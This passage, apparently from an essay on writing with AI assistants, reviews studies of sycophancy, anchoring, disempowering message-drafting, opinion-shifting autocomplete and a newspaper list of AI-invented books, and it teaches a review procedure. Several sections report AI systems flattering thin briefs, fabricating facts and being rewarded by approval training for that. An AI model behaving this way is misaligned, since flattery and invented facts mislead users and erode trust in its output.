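| Tone policing: softening strong or informal language | 5 |

The researchers provoked the model on purpose, so the counts are weak evidence of how often a writer would meet these habits in ordinary use. To test for sycophancy, they used an odd prompt, saying they were thinking of brushing their teeth with soda and asking, "Creative, right?" The three researchers agreed only slightly more than chance would predict on which replies were sycophantic, although this measure of agreement tends to be low when nearly every answer is yes. They were also judging chats they had run themselves.

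Anchoring matters most for someone who started with a short brief. To test for anchoring, the researchers told the model to stop and do something completely different. In five of the six folktale chats, it stayed too close to what came before. If the AI has guessed that the pool film should be sad and the filmmaker asks for another approach, she may get a second sad narration with a new opening. Starting a new chat with a fuller brief would at least remove the first draft from the conversation.

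Sycophancy does its damage earlier. An assistant that calls her 15 words a wonderful idea gives her no reason to add the other 85.

Li and colleagues suggest that these habits are often by-products of making models safe. That may be true of moralising, but the study can't show it because it had no less restricted model for comparison. Moralising was also more common with harmless subjects than sensitive ones, in five chats out of 12 compared with one. The researchers think the model may have been more cautious about the sensitive subjects and said less.

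### When people hand over personal messages

People sometimes give an assistant even more to decide when they are writing about their own lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and two outside groups, looked for what they call disempowerment. They used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without reading them individually. A conversation can disempower someone by distorting their picture of reality, replacing their judgement about what is right, or leading them to act against their own values.

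The third kind is the closest to creative work. In some conversations, people repeatedly asked what to send to a romantic interest, and Claude wrote complete messages, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. The users appeared to send these with little or no change and come back for the next one. The whole point of such a message is that it comes from the sender, as with a wedding speech or a memoir.

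The most common kind of severe case, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), and the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% for software development.

These figures mostly describe a risk rather than actual harm. Someone who sends a drafted breakup message word for word may have found that it said exactly what they meant. The researchers could see only one conversation at a time and usually couldn't tell what the person valued, so they looked for signs such as regret. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude had written or coached them through, and many later said they regretted it. "It wasn't me" was a typical comment. Others may have felt the same without telling Claude.

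### Why approval is a poor training signal here

People can rate a conversation with Claude thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. But the share was well below average when a conversation contained signs, often including regret, that the person had already acted against their own values.

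This matters because companies use human approval in training. A common method is to collect people's preferences between answers, train a second model to predict them, and train the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly. A user who rates a chat when it ends may not have sent the message yet. The rating then reflects relief at having something to send, and it doesn't change if the message goes badly a day later.

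This can favour the wrong behaviour, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 people ask for help with a difficult message to a friend. If the assistant writes it at once, 90 approve, but 30 of those later regret sending it. If it first asks what they want the friend to understand, the question annoys some people and only 70 approve, but just five of those later have regrets. Writing at once gets more immediate approval, by 90 to 70, but asking first leaves more people who approved and had no regrets, by 65 to 60.

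Clarifying questions are at a particular disadvantage in this kind of training because they annoy people immediately, and people never see the bad drafts that the questions prevent. Praise for a thin brief has an advantage because it pleases people immediately and any harm comes later.

The rating data can't show that people prefer being disempowered. Only some users leave ratings, and each one covers a whole conversation, which may have been helpful in other ways. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. Some users may also want to hand over these decisions and be content with that choice afterward.

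Sharma and colleagues therefore tested one of these second models, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and used the model to pick the best one. Giving it more answers to choose from barely changed how often it picked a disempowering one. So this model did little to make Claude more or less likely to take over people's decisions.

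Approval is still useful for judging many things a writer cares about. If the filmmaker asks for a joke and laughs, her thumbs-up is good evidence that the joke worked. It is much weaker evidence that a narration expresses her own view of the pool, at least if she clicks as soon as the draft arrives. Companies also train models on examples based on documents such as the Model Spec and Claude's constitution, and this training can reward asking a question even when users wouldn't. Sharma and colleagues recommend also considering longer-term outcomes and having assistants check in with people from time to time. For a personal message, the assistant could ask the next day whether the sender would still send it.

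## Reviewing the drafts and images that come back

The filmmaker keeps asking herself what to say next when she writes her own narration, but when she reviews a draft, she asks whether the existing text is good enough. Suppose the AI's narration calls the pool the place where generations learned to swim. The line is true, reads well and doesn't conflict with her brief, so she will probably keep it, even though she might never have thought of writing it and it takes up space in a short film.

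### Writing in response to suggestions

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied this change by having 19 people write a short post about whether social media is good for society. The editor suggested a continuation whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. Right afterwards, each person watched a replay of the session with a researcher, who paused it at key moments to ask what they had been thinking.

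The assistant ran on a version of GPT-3, which was already very old, and the researchers instructed it to argue for one side so that its influence would be easier to see. The results therefore describe an extreme case, not ordinary autocomplete.

Bhat and colleagues describe three steps. In "attention capture," the writer stops working out their next sentence to read a suggestion that appears at the cursor. One participant, a trained writer, typed fast to keep suggestions from appearing. In "agreement-governed inclusion," the writer keeps a suggestion if they agree with it, or at least don't disagree. A participant who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media accepted several critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong." In "post-hoc personalization," the writer shortens the text, rewords it or adds an example from their own life, but usually keeps the idea.

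Rejecting a suggestion didn't always end its influence. Two participants disliked what the AI suggested and argued against it, so they still wrote about the topic it had raised.

Most participants felt in control because they could delete anything. "I always thought that if I disagreed with it, I could take it back," one said. They could remove any suggestion, but they had no say over which ideas the AI suggested. Some also stopped using the control they had. One read the suggestions in full for the first few sentences, then began pressing Tab without reading to the end.

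To see whether this held for more people, the researchers analysed 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment with a similar task. In 829 sessions, the writer had an AI assistant that either praised or criticised social media, and in the other 462 the writer had no AI. A language model sorted the essays and the suggestions into 20 topics.

On average, about 31% of an AI-assisted essay came from the AI, but people who used it finished only about 7.5% sooner than those who didn't. Suggestions were on the screen for nearly two minutes of a roughly four-minute session, so reading them probably took up much of the time people saved by typing less.

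In the group with the critical assistant, 18.6% of the suggestions were about addiction and distraction. That topic made up 14.5% of the text people submitted, and they had written about half of that themselves. Across all topics, seeing at least one suggestion multiplied the odds of writing about a topic by 3.97, and the odds of writing about it in one's own words by 1.65. A 20% chance would rise to about 50% in the first case and 29% in the second.

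The 1.65 figure is the evidence for influence without copying, but it is weaker than it looks. The assistant based its suggestions on what the person had typed, so someone already writing about addiction would have seen more suggestions about addiction. Comparing the groups avoids this problem, because the researchers assigned each person's assistant. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without AI, and people with the positive one wrote more about global connections. But those totals include text that people accepted from the AI. So the suggestions clearly changed what people wrote about, but it's less certain how much they did so when people didn't copy them.

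### Shifts in opinion

An assistant like this can also change what people think. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total. In one, people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured it. Afterwards, those who had seen the suggestions were almost half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than those who had written alone.

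In *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), views shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions. Views shifted less in another group that read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, so reading new arguments doesn't seem to explain the whole effect.

The other experiment used GPT-4 and covered four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. People who wrote with the AI moved towards its side from the views they had given weeks earlier, while the others didn't. Warning some people about the bias before they started and telling others straight afterwards made no difference. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced," as Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports.

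These experiments come closest to repeating the *Reactive Writers* findings with newer models, but GPT-4 is now old too, and the researchers again told the AI which side to take. The filmmaker's assistant has no such instruction, but it could still choose the closure as the subject of her film. After an hour of editing that draft, she might come to believe that the closure was always her subject. This is a guess based on experiments with short political essays, and the researchers measured opinions only soon after people finished writing.

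### How often people leave a draft unchanged

In an early study, *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 444 professionals, including marketers and grant writers, realistic tasks such as writing a press release, and let half of them use ChatGPT for the second task. Of that half, 68% said they had submitted ChatGPT's first answer without editing it. On average, the group stayed active for only about three minutes after pasting in a large block of text.

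It isn't obvious that the participants relied on ChatGPT too much. Professionals in the same occupations graded the work without knowing how it was produced. They gave it no higher grades than raw ChatGPT output, and participants who stayed active for longer after pasting didn't get better grades. This held even for those who earned a bonus for high grades. Leaving the text alone was quicker and, as far as the graders could tell, just as good. But the participants were writing for imaginary employers, so they had few intentions of their own that the text could fail to express.

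Some of them may also have reviewed the text without changing it. People with ChatGPT said they spent more than half of their time editing. They took 17 minutes on average, so this would be over eight minutes, but they were active for only three minutes after pasting. Perhaps they counted reading the answer in the chat window as editing.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer figure. In the main study, 1,501 British adults rated how far they agreed with each of three political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words on each. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a paragraph based on the person's rating, reasons or own paragraph, and the researchers asked the person to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

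Everyone had just written their own version, but they edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of the edits were tiny. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. This is a problem for the argument that people should write first so that they have something to compare the draft with.

By contrast, workers in Epoch AI's poll reported that only 6% of AI outputs went through unchanged. Stakes may explain part of the gap, since nobody in the experiment had to publish the paragraph, and Röttger and colleagues expect people to edit more when it matters to them. Length could also explain much of it. Suppose each sentence has a 5% chance of needing a change. A six-sentence paragraph would then need at least one change about 26% of the time, and a 40-sentence report 87% of the time. Two equally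 careful people could have very different rates of unedited drafts because one works on longer texts.

People's accounts of how carefully they check may be a poor guide to what they do. In *Human or machine?*, a study of people correcting translations, 93% of the 60 participants said they check a text more carefully when they believe AI produced it. But the writers in the political experiment knew AI had produced the paragraph, and most changed nothing.

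### How an unedited draft makes the writer seem

Röttger and colleagues then had about 10,000 other people rate the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI-assisted paragraphs made their writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic, but 3.7 points less angry. The writers' political opinions also seemed about 4.5 points more extreme. The rated paragraphs included any edits the writers had made.

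Most writers said they wouldn't want AI to make their views seem more extreme, yet they passed up the chance to tone the paragraphs down. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, those who saw a warning that AI tends to make views seem more extreme edited no more often than those who saw no warning.

Perhaps the warning was too general to use. People learned from it that AI text tends to be more extreme, but not which sentence had gone too far. Or people may have noticed the added extremity and decided the text was still worth using. When the researchers had software pick the paragraphs least likely to distort the writer's position, the added extremity fell from 7.4 points to 3.4, but people preferred the AI's version to their own in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. The chosen paragraphs also seemed less clear and less confident, and people liked clarity and confidence. Whether this counts as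 over-reliance depends on whether we judge by what the writers said they wanted or by what they chose.

Giving the AI more to work with reduced the changes in how writers came across but didn't remove them. The average change over the 20 scales was 10.5 points when the AI had only the person's numerical rating and 4.8 points when it rewrote a full paragraph. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) similarly found that language models asked to edit people's essays changed the writing throughout and used roughly twice as much emotional language, both positive and negative. So the filmmaker could write a dry narration herself, ask for a light edit, and get back something much more emotional.

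### Editing a translation and translating afresh

Literary translation is a more direct test of how a draft affects creative choices. The original story determines what happens and who says what, so two translations differ mainly in how the translators chose to word it.

*Creativity in translation* (Guerberof-Arenas and Toral, 2022) compared human, machine and corrected machine translations of a science fiction story by Kurt Vonnegut. Two professionals translated the story into Catalan and two into Dutch. Each translated one half from scratch and corrected a machine translation of the other half. Five other literary translators then scored all three versions without knowing which was which.

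The researchers had marked 185 places in the story that called for some invention, such as metaphors, puns and slang. A translation earned credit for a "creative shift" when it departed from the literal wording there, for example by using a different image. It lost credit for errors and regained some for unusually good solutions. With 2,548 words in the story, the score was

100 × (creative shifts ÷ 185 − (error points − praise points) ÷ 2,548)

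One creative shift, meaning a good departure from the literal wording, added 0.54 to the score. A critical error carried a 15-point penalty, which lowered the score by 0.59, slightly more than one creative shift raised it.

All five reviewers scored the fresh translation highest, the edited one next and the raw machine output lowest. They also often considered the edited version unfit to publish. The translators thought editing was faster but took more effort. Each translator worked both ways, so the difference in scores probably isn't due to some being better translators than others.

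The machine system in that study tended to translate literally, which modern language models do less. *Extending CREAMT* (Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test in which four professionals translated part of Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* into Italian. The researchers compared translating from scratch with editing drafts from three language models, one of which they had trained on fiction.

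| | Total minutes | Creative shifts per opportunity | Automatic quality score | Creativity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated from scratch | 116 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 25.5% |
| Edited GPT-4 draft | 64 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 26.5% |
| Edited draft from fiction-trained Mistral | 87 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 24.9% |
| Edited GPT-3.5 draft | 120 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 20.1% |

Editing the GPT-4 draft took a little over half as long as translating from scratch, and the result scored about the same for creativity. The time reported for GPT-3.5 is doubtful because it conflicts with Castaldo and colleagues' statement that translating from scratch took longest.

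This makes editing look much better than it did in 2022, but the two scores measure different things. The creativity score here is the rate of creative shifts multiplied by a quality score from software. The quality score hardly varied, so the ranking depends almost entirely on how often the translators departed from a literal translation. Nobody judged whether a publisher would accept the results. With only four translators, each working on different passages in each condition, we can conclude very little from a one-point difference.

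Some examples show how a draft can keep an editor close to its wording. Atwood describes a "cheap do-it-yourself enlightenment handbook, Nirvana for halfwits." The person translating from scratch wrote something like "a shoddy self-revelation manual for suckers." GPT-3.5's draft began with the Italian for "a kind of cheap manual," and the editor found another way to say "cheap" but kept the rest of that opening. However, an editor working from a different draft turned "She's got her own ideas" into the Italian for "we have different opinions about it," a much freer translation than the one written from scratch.

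*Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026), which also used an excerpt from *Oryx and Crake*, found that machine translations differed from human ones most at the emotional high points. Editing brought them closer to the human versions but didn't always eliminate the difference, especially when the machine draft was poor. A reviewer with limited time therefore has reason to spend more of it on the most emotional passages. In the pool film, that might be the ending, where Maureen tells a boy to straighten his legs.

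### Choosing and regenerating images

Reviewing a picture usually involves less editing than reviewing a script. The person mostly keeps it, picks another or asks for a new version.

Suppose the filmmaker wants a storyboard picture with Maureen on the left of the frame in early morning light. If one picture in three gets her position right and one in four gets the light right, and the two are independent, then one in 12 gets both, so the filmmaker should expect to generate about 12 pictures. At the prices Doki's users could pay, 12 stills would cost 48 cents and 12 clips more than $38, so it makes sense to settle as much as possible in stills before generating clips.

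Drafts made from the same brief often share its faults. If the model takes "early light" to mean a sunset, all 12 pictures will have the wrong light, and choosing the best one won't fix it. When every option has the same fault, she should change the brief instead of generating more. She also has to check the whole picture each time, because a new version may fix the light but change Maureen's swimming costume.

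Looking at pictures can also narrow what she thinks of. Designers call it "fixation" when someone gets stuck on a limited set of ideas, often taken from an example they have seen. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), designers sketched ideas for a chatbot's avatar. Those who saw AI-generated images became more fixated than those who used ordinary sources of inspiration or none. Sometimes they moved away from their starting example and fixated on the AI's images instead.

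The researchers thought people could get stuck both when writing the prompt and when responding to the pictures. *Inkspire* (2025), which presents a sketching tool for designers, similarly warns that people may just copy keywords from the design brief into the prompt. Doing this limits the pictures before the person has seen any.

Later evidence is mixed. *Inkspire* describes the experiments on AI and fixation as contradictory, since generating images also gives people more ideas to choose from. It cites older research in which polished images caused more fixation than rough sketches, and therefore experiments with showing designers rougher versions of AI images. If the older research applies here, fixation may have worsened as image generators have improved. The older finding would also fit the experiment in which people made more varied images when they explored several directions before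 refining one.

The filmmaker risks judging later pictures by the first good one. If that picture shows Maureen alone in an empty pool, the filmmaker may compare the next ten on how well they convey solitude, although her film is about people meeting. She could avoid some of this by writing down three different ways to show the scene before generating any pictures.

Clips take longer to review, because a good opening frame says little about the next eight seconds.

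### A reading list with ten invented books

In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist. The list credited the invented books to real authors. One was a climate novel called *Tidewater Dreams*, supposedly by Isabel Allende. The list was part of a supplement from King Features, which sells material to newspapers, and it also ran in the *Philadelphia Inquirer*. The freelance writer who used AI to produce the list said he normally checked such material but had not this time.

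Close reading would probably not have caught the mistake, because Allende could easily have written a novel like the one described. To catch it, someone had to look for the book in a library catalogue or on the publisher's website.

The writer could have done this for the whole list in perhaps 15 minutes. King Features could have done it before selling the supplement, and the newspapers before printing it. The *Sun-Times* newsroom didn't write or approve the supplement, so its editors never had the chance. Each company may have assumed that an earlier one had checked.

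Even a small spot check would very likely have been enough. Someone who looked up one title at random had a two in three chance of finding a fake. With three titles, they would have missed the problem only if all three came from the five real books:

(5/15) × (4/14) × (3/13) ≈ 0.02

So three searches had a 98% chance of finding at least one fake book, but only because so many of the 15 were fake. If just one had been fake, the chance would have been 20%. A spot check can show that a draft is unreliable throughout, but it is likely to miss a single mistake in a mostly accurate one.

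As models get better, drafts with one mistake become more common than drafts with ten, so spot checks become less useful for work where any mistake matters. The documentary maker who got the year of the factory's closure wrong had a single error to find, and she could have caught it only by looking up that date.

### A procedure for reviewing a draft

Each step below addresses a way that review failed in these experiments or in the reading list. Nobody has tested the steps together, so their order is a judgement about how to avoid wasted work.

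| Step | What it catches |
|---|---|
| Before opening the draft, write one sentence on what the piece should say | A draft about the wrong subject |
| Read it through without editing, then list its main points | Ideas that got in because they weren't wrong, and points that are missing |
| Look up every name, date, title and quotation outside the AI tool | Invented or mistaken facts |
| Mark anything stronger, warmer or more certain than you would say aloud | Changes in tone and in the strength of opinions |
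| Rewrite the most important passage without looking at the draft, then compare the two | Wording that is acceptable but flat |
| After any AI revision, compare the new version with the old one | Changes nobody asked for |

Reviewing the main points comes before checking facts because there is no reason to verify a paragraph that will be cut. This step also does the most to change the question from "Is this acceptable?" back to "What do I want to say?" The filmmaker can ask of each point on the list whether she would add it if the draft had left it out. She would probably not add the line about generations learning to swim, but she would certainly add the teenagers and pensioners.

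Writing the one-sentence statement takes little effort. Mor Naaman, who worked on both *Reactive Writers* and the opinion experiments, does something similar. He told Science News that he turns to AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. But the people in the political experiment had whole paragraphs of their own and still accepted most of the AI's paragraphs unchanged. Having an earlier version may not help much unless the person compares it with the draft.

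Checking a draft's facts requires a source other than the assistant that wrote it, because the assistant may repeat its own mistake. Only a person can confirm some of the facts in the pool film, such as whether Maureen really swims at seven every morning, so the filmmaker should ask her.

Reading aloud is a reasonable way to check the tone of a narration, since someone will have to speak it. She might be embarrassed to say "this pool is the beating heart of our community" to Maureen, even if it looks fine on the screen. Reading aloud also makes her judge particular sentences, which the general warnings in Röttger and colleagues' experiment did not require.

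Rewriting takes the longest, so she should save it for one or two passages, such as the opening and the ending. If her version is worse, she can keep the AI's and will at least have compared it with something. Comparing versions after a revision is much quicker, because most word processors can highlight the differences. She should compare them even when she asked only for a grammar check.

She can reread the same sentence about what the piece should say before choosing between images. She should check each new version in full, including the parts she didn't ask to change, and watch every clip to the end before putting it in the film.

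Most drafts don't need all of this. A birthday rhyme needs one reading, mainly to check the name and age. A list of facts for publication needs every item looked up, even if nobody cares about the prose. The filmmaker's narration needs the whole procedure because it makes claims about real people and she wants it to express her own view of the pool.

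## Checking how much of the finished work is the AI's and how similar it is to other work

Once the filmmaker has finished her narration, she may want to know how much of it came from the AI, and whether somebody making a film about a different pool would end up with much the same script. A narration with more AI text isn't necessarily more like other scripts. If her brief was unusual, a narration she copied in full from the AI could be unlike any other. She could also type every word herself and still follow an outline that the AI gives to everybody.

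### Measures of reliance

The simplest measure is the share of the finished text that matches the AI's word for word. Researchers have to decide how long a match must be to count, since any two scripts about swimming are likely to share a phrase such as "in the water". In the experiment with Engage-to-Unlock, a tool that generated text only after people had made a start themselves, Su and colleagues counted runs of at least eight words. This measure would find no copying if a writer took the AI's text and changed every eighth word.

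Edit distance is the smallest number of words that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the AI's draft into the finished text. It suits work that starts from a complete draft, but it is a poor measure of how much thought people put into their changes. Correcting a date after an hour in the archive counts as one edit. Moving a 60-word paragraph from the start of a script to the end counts as about 120 edits (60 deletions and 60 additions).

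Acceptance rate is the number of suggestions a person accepts divided by the number they see. It doesn't measure how large a suggestion is or whether the person keeps it. A writer may delete a suggestion a minute after accepting it. If the filmmaker generates 12 pictures of Maureen and uses one, her acceptance rate is about 8%, but the picture in the film is entirely the AI's.

Researchers can also compare the vocabulary of two texts. Simply counting shared words works badly, because many of them will be words like "the" and "and". A method called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives a word a higher score if the text uses it often and a lower score if many other texts use it too:

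times the word appears in the text × log(texts in the collection ÷ texts containing the word)

Suppose the collection contains 100 narrations and we use base-10 logarithms. "The" appears in all 100, so it scores 0. "Pool" and "council" each appear in ten, so they score 1 per use, and "Maureen" appears in only one, so it scores 2 per use.

Cosine similarity then compares the two texts' lists of scores. It multiplies the two scores for each word, adds up the results and adjusts for the overall size of each list, so that a text doesn't score highly just for being long. If the AI's draft uses "pool" and "Maureen" once each, and the finished text uses "pool" and "council" once each, only "pool" contributes to the top of the fraction:

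(1 × 1) ÷ (√(1² + 2²) × √(1² + 1²)) ≈ 0.32

Identical texts score 1, and texts with no distinctive words in common score 0. The measure ignores word order and treats "lamp" and "light" as unrelated.

### A copied idea and a copied brief

Suppose the filmmaker asks the AI how to open the film, and it suggests:

> Start with the sound of splashing before viewers see the pool.

She likes the idea and writes in her script:

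> We hear swimmers while the screen is still black.

Later, the AI's draft of the narration includes this sentence, which she keeps:

> Maureen swims at seven every morning and has taught half the town's teenagers to dive.

| | Opening | Sentence about Maureen |
|---|---|---|
| Share copied | 0% | 100% |
| TF-IDF similarity | 0 | 1 |
| Edit distance | 11 words, as many as the AI wrote | 0 words |
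| Where the content came from | The AI | Her brief |

All three measures give the wrong impression of who contributed what. The two versions of the opening share only the word "the", although the AI came up with the idea. The sentence about Maureen matches perfectly because the filmmaker wrote a good brief and the AI repeated nearly all of it.

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) uses a measure that deals with the second problem. It splits the finished text into overlapping runs of words and counts a run as the AI's only if it appears in an AI answer but not in the prompt that produced the answer. The sentence about Maureen has 13 three-word runs, 12 of which are in the brief, so the AI's share drops from 100% to 8%, but the opening would still score zero.

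### Influence without copying

Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, looked for signs of AI influence beyond copied text. Their 47 participants read a short story by O. Henry in which a man waits for an old friend who has become a policeman. They did two tasks, judging whether the man was wise to wait and rewriting the final scene from the policeman's point of view. Each participant had an AI suggestion for one of the tasks, either a complete answer for the judgement or a five-point outline for the scene.

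The researchers compared every text with the AI's suggestion, including texts by people who had never seen it. They needed this baseline because people writing about the same story will use many of the same words anyway.

| Similarity to the AI's suggestion | Judgement, no AI | Judgement, full answer | Scene, no AI | Scene, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.104 | 0.128 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
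| Weighted words | 0.035 | 0.061 | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| Meaning | 0.670 | 0.707 | 0.615 | 0.643 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.070 | 0.147 | 0.011 | 0.036 |

The weighted measure closely resembles TF-IDF, but it is based on how many sentences contain a word instead of how many texts do. To compare meaning, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

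People who saw the full answer wrote texts that were clearly closer to it on every measure except meaning. With the outline, only tone clearly changed. This is only weak evidence that outlines influence people less. About half the participants received each, but 22 people said they had used the outline and only 15 the full answer. An outline mostly gives people an order of events, which none of these measures detects well. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the outline from the effect of the task, because the outline always came with the same task.

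People who had no AI scored 0.67 for similarity in meaning, so a score of 0.70 is weaker evidence of borrowing than it seems without that baseline.

Welzel and Vincent then built an editor that shows these similarities as bars beside the text, and four students tried it. One noticed a bar jump when they pasted something in, and another tried to make the bars go down. A third concluded, "I could rely more on it from what I'm seeing on the panel." The bars evidently made the students think about their use of AI, but four is too few to tell whether the bars improved anyone's decisions. A writer could also lower the bars by swapping in synonyms while keeping every idea.

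### Better stories that are more alike

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether AI makes people's writing more similar, though it is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-4. In the experiment, 293 people were asked to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. One group could ask the AI for one three-sentence idea, another could ask for up to five, and the rest had no AI. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

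Stories scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (roughly, how publishable they were) when writers had up to five ideas available. Writers who had done poorly on a creativity test gained the most, while those who had done well gained little.

The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, their similarity to the average story in their group rose by 0.87 points for writers offered one AI idea and by 0.72 for those offered up to five. The unaided stories covered a range of only 8.1 points, so these increases were about 11% and 9% of that range. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each writer benefits from the AI but readers get a narrower range of stories. It is unclear how much readers would mind a change of this size, since each rater read only six stories and had little chance to notice it.

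Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, combined the results of 28 studies. People with AI help produced work that was 0.27 standard deviations more creative but 0.86 less diverse. The diversity estimate is less certain because it comes from only six experiments in four studies, compared with 21 results for creativity, and the results of those six varied widely. Leaving out the most unusual experiment reduces the drop in diversity to 0.66.

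Two of the six experiments were Doshi and Hauser's own, so the analysis is only partly independent of their study. One of the others seems to have compared people's work with work AI produced alone, which tends to show a bigger difference. For example, *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports that Moon and colleagues found essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4.

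### When more people use the same AI

Newer models still give similar answers to the same question. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) asked for explanations of why the stars might be disappearing one by one. One person suggested that the world is an illusion and its artist is erasing the stars, another suggested a huge cloud, and a third suggested aliens feeding on the stars' energy. Three answers from the model Qwen3 all involved a sheet or wave of dark matter drifting across the galaxy.

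The researchers collected 4,400 of these explanations and very short stories, dividing the work between people and AI in different ways. Quality improved most when people just took the AI's answer, but variety also fell most. When the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the final text, the explanations were more varied than unaided ones, and the stories were only slightly less varied. Results were less varied when people supplied the ideas and the AI did the writing. This broadly matches Li and colleagues' study of chains of story writers, in which the most varied AI-assisted stories were those where a person made the last revision.

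Nguyen and colleagues also worked out how variety changes as more people adopt the tool. They measured variety as the average difference between two works picked at random. If a share *x* of people use the AI, it equals

(1 − x)² × D(unaided) + x² × D(assisted) + 2x(1 − x) × D(between)

The three parts cover pairs of unaided works, pairs of AI-assisted works, and pairs with one of each. In an invented example, the average difference is 0.50 between two unaided works, 0.30 between two assisted works, and 0.60 between an unaided work and an assisted one.

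| Share of people using AI | Average difference |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.525 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

In this example, the first people to use AI add variety because their work is unlike everybody else's. With these numbers, variety peaks when a quarter of people use AI, then falls because pairs of similar assisted works become more common. An experiment that compares everybody using AI with nobody using it would miss the early rise.

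Several of the researchers' own curves peaked in the middle like this when the tool used five models and a range of invented personas instead of a single model. Using several models and personas also produced more variety in most of the other comparisons. But the researchers simulated adoption by mixing works from separate groups, and in practice the people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't.

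### What people do with similar drafts

Jo and Raghavan let people use a chatbot more freely. In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories, and in another, 400 wrote product pitches for a digital camera. Half of each group had GPT-5 mini and had to use it at least once. The researchers offered some people bonuses for originality and others for technical quality.

The AI's first full drafts were much alike, and many of the stories began with "I woke up". After people edited the drafts and asked for changes, the finished pieces varied much more, but they were still more alike than unaided ones in 19 of the 28 comparisons that used embeddings. The finished stories were hardly more alike in wording than unaided stories, but they were still more alike in content and style, even though everyone had up to five minutes to plan their story before they could use the AI.

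People who kept little of the AI's text wrote stories about as varied as those written without AI. This doesn't prove that keeping less text preserved variety, because people with unusual ideas may also have found the AI's text less useful. The researchers also assigned bonuses at random, which gives better evidence. Among people who could use AI, those offered a bonus for originality wrote clearly more varied pitches than those offered a bonus for quality, and kept less of the AI's text. The same pattern was less clear in the stories. The more original work scored somewhat lower for technical quality.

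### The Engage-to-Unlock essays

Su and colleagues found no such loss of variety in their essays on the four-day week. To measure semantic dispersion, or how much the essays differed in meaning, they used an embedding model to turn each essay into 3,072 numbers, which serve as its coordinates. The dispersion D is the average squared distance from each essay to the centre of its group.

To see how this works, imagine that each essay has only one number. Essays at 1, 3 and 5 have their centre at 3, so D is (4 + 0 + 4) ÷ 3, or about 2.67. Essays at 2, 3 and 4 have a D of about 0.67. The researchers compared each group with people who had no AI by using the index

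1 − D ÷ D(human)

If the first set is the human one, the second set's index is 75%, meaning that its dispersion is 75% lower than the human set's. A negative index means that a set is more varied than the human one.

| Essays | Dispersion | Index |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.179 | 0% |
| Engage-to-Unlock | 0.187 | −4.5% |
| Time-matched | 0.188 | −4.8% |
| Standard chatbot | 0.188 | −5.0% |
| AI alone | 0.065 | 64% |

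The essays written with AI help were about as varied as the unaided ones, though Su and colleagues didn't formally test the differences and don't claim that the groups were equal. The difference in variety between the AI's own essays and those from the groups of people is far too large to be chance, but some of it may come from length. The AI's essays averaged 496 words, compared with about 277 to 308 for the groups of people. The AI also wrote all of its essays from the same instructions, whereas people made different requests.

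The standard chatbot made people's essays more like AI-written ones. Along the direction in which the essays differed most, the average essay written with it was about a quarter of the way from the average unaided essay to the average AI essay. With Engage-to-Unlock, the average essay was about 8% of the way.

### Why the results disagree

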